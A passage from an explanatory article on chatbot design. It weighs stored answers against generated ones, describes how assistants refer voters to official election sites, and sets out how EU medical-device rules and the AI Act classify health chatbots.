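Putting stored answers first doesn't always reduce errors. In the earlier worked example, the stored-answer system answered 600 of 1,000 questions and got 24 wrong, while the generator made 57 errors on all 1,000. If the generator handles only the other 400 questions, the combination makes fewer errors than the generator alone only if the generator would have made more than 24 errors on the first 600. If the generator's errors are spread evenly, it would have made about 34 there, and the combination makes 47 errors instead of 57. But common questions are usually easier, and if the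 generator would have made only 10 errors on those 600, the combination makes 71. If the generator makes only 19 errors in total, the combination at this threshold always makes more, because the stored answers alone account for 24.

The developer should raise the match threshold when adding a generator. Without a generator, a question just below the threshold gets no answer, but a generator may answer it well. If a wrong stored answer and a wrong generated answer do equal harm, the system should return the stored answer only when it is more likely to be right. Common questions in familiar wording will still get stored answers, and doubtful matches will go to the generator.

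The two sources can also contradict each other if an editor corrects the web page but not the FAQ. A developer can reduce this risk by linking each stored answer to its source page and suspending the answer when the page changes. Editors can also use the questions that reach the generator to decide which entries to write next.

### Referring voters to official sites

General assistants do something similar when they send voters to an official site. Before the 2024 US elections, OpenAI said ChatGPT would direct people who asked questions such as where to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. Anthropic said it would offer a link to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide, to people who asked Claude for voting information. Both statements are now nearly three years old.

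A referral is a very short stored answer. It can't misstate a deadline, and it stays correct as long as the linked site does. It still depends on the system recognising which questions need a referral, and on what voters do next. States United found that most of ChatGPT's responses left out the state's election website, though some of these may have named CanIVote.org instead. Google's switch to lists of links was a stricter version of the referral policy.

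The developers of ElectionBot-SC let users choose among its three sources of answers. AI4Society's *AAAI 25 SafeChat Workshop* explains that the chatbot encourages people to judge these sources critically. That is reasonable for a research demonstration with university students. But someone who doesn't know a deadline will struggle to tell which of three answers is right, so a public service should choose the answer itself.

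### How EU rules treat health chatbots

A health service in the European Union also has to consider whether its chatbot is a medical device. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for a planned chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. The team, which included designers and legal scholars, presents its conclusions as interpretation because regulators may judge a particular product differently.

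Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A wooden stick is a food accessory if it holds an ice lolly and a medical device if a doctor uses it to press down a patient's tongue. Similarly, a chatbot that explains that a drooping face and a weak arm may indicate a stroke is probably only providing information. If it is designed to assess a user's reported symptoms and tell them to seek emergency care, it may be a device. An editor could have written both messages in advance, so a chatbot that uses only stored answers can still fall under the regulation.

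Once software counts as a device, its class depends largely on the harm that an error could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Purpose therefore matters more than architecture, since a patient who wrongly stops taking a blood thinner faces the same danger whether the advice came from a script or a language model.

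Under these rules, a fixed message with a crisis line's number generally doesn't make a chatbot a medical device, but software that automatically alerts a doctor probably does, and is likely to fall in Class IIb. By this reasoning, the Indian chatbot would probably be a medical device in Europe, because its triage step assesses a woman's symptoms and tells her how urgently she needs care.

Architecture matters more under the EU's AI Act. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that uses only if-then rules or decision trees, even if it is a medical device. Adding language processing or machine learning brings it under the Act. A system that matches questions by their embeddings would therefore count as AI even if people wrote every answer. Any AI system that is a medical device of Class IIa or above automatically counts as high-risk.

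SafeGenChat applies the Act's four risk levels to single messages. The Act assigns those levels to whole systems according to their use, so a keyword score for one question doesn't determine a chatbot's legal position. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, occasional replies outside a chatbot's stated role don't change its status as a device, but repeated ones may lead a regulator to reassess it.

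Architecture also affects how hard it is to prove that a device is safe. A manufacturer can have clinicians review every scripted reply in advance. With RAG, it can trace answers to approved documents but has to show that the search and matching work. A purely generative chatbot needs the most extensive testing, and Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of none that had been certified. They found a certified RAG system, Prof. Valmed, a Class IIb device that supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment.
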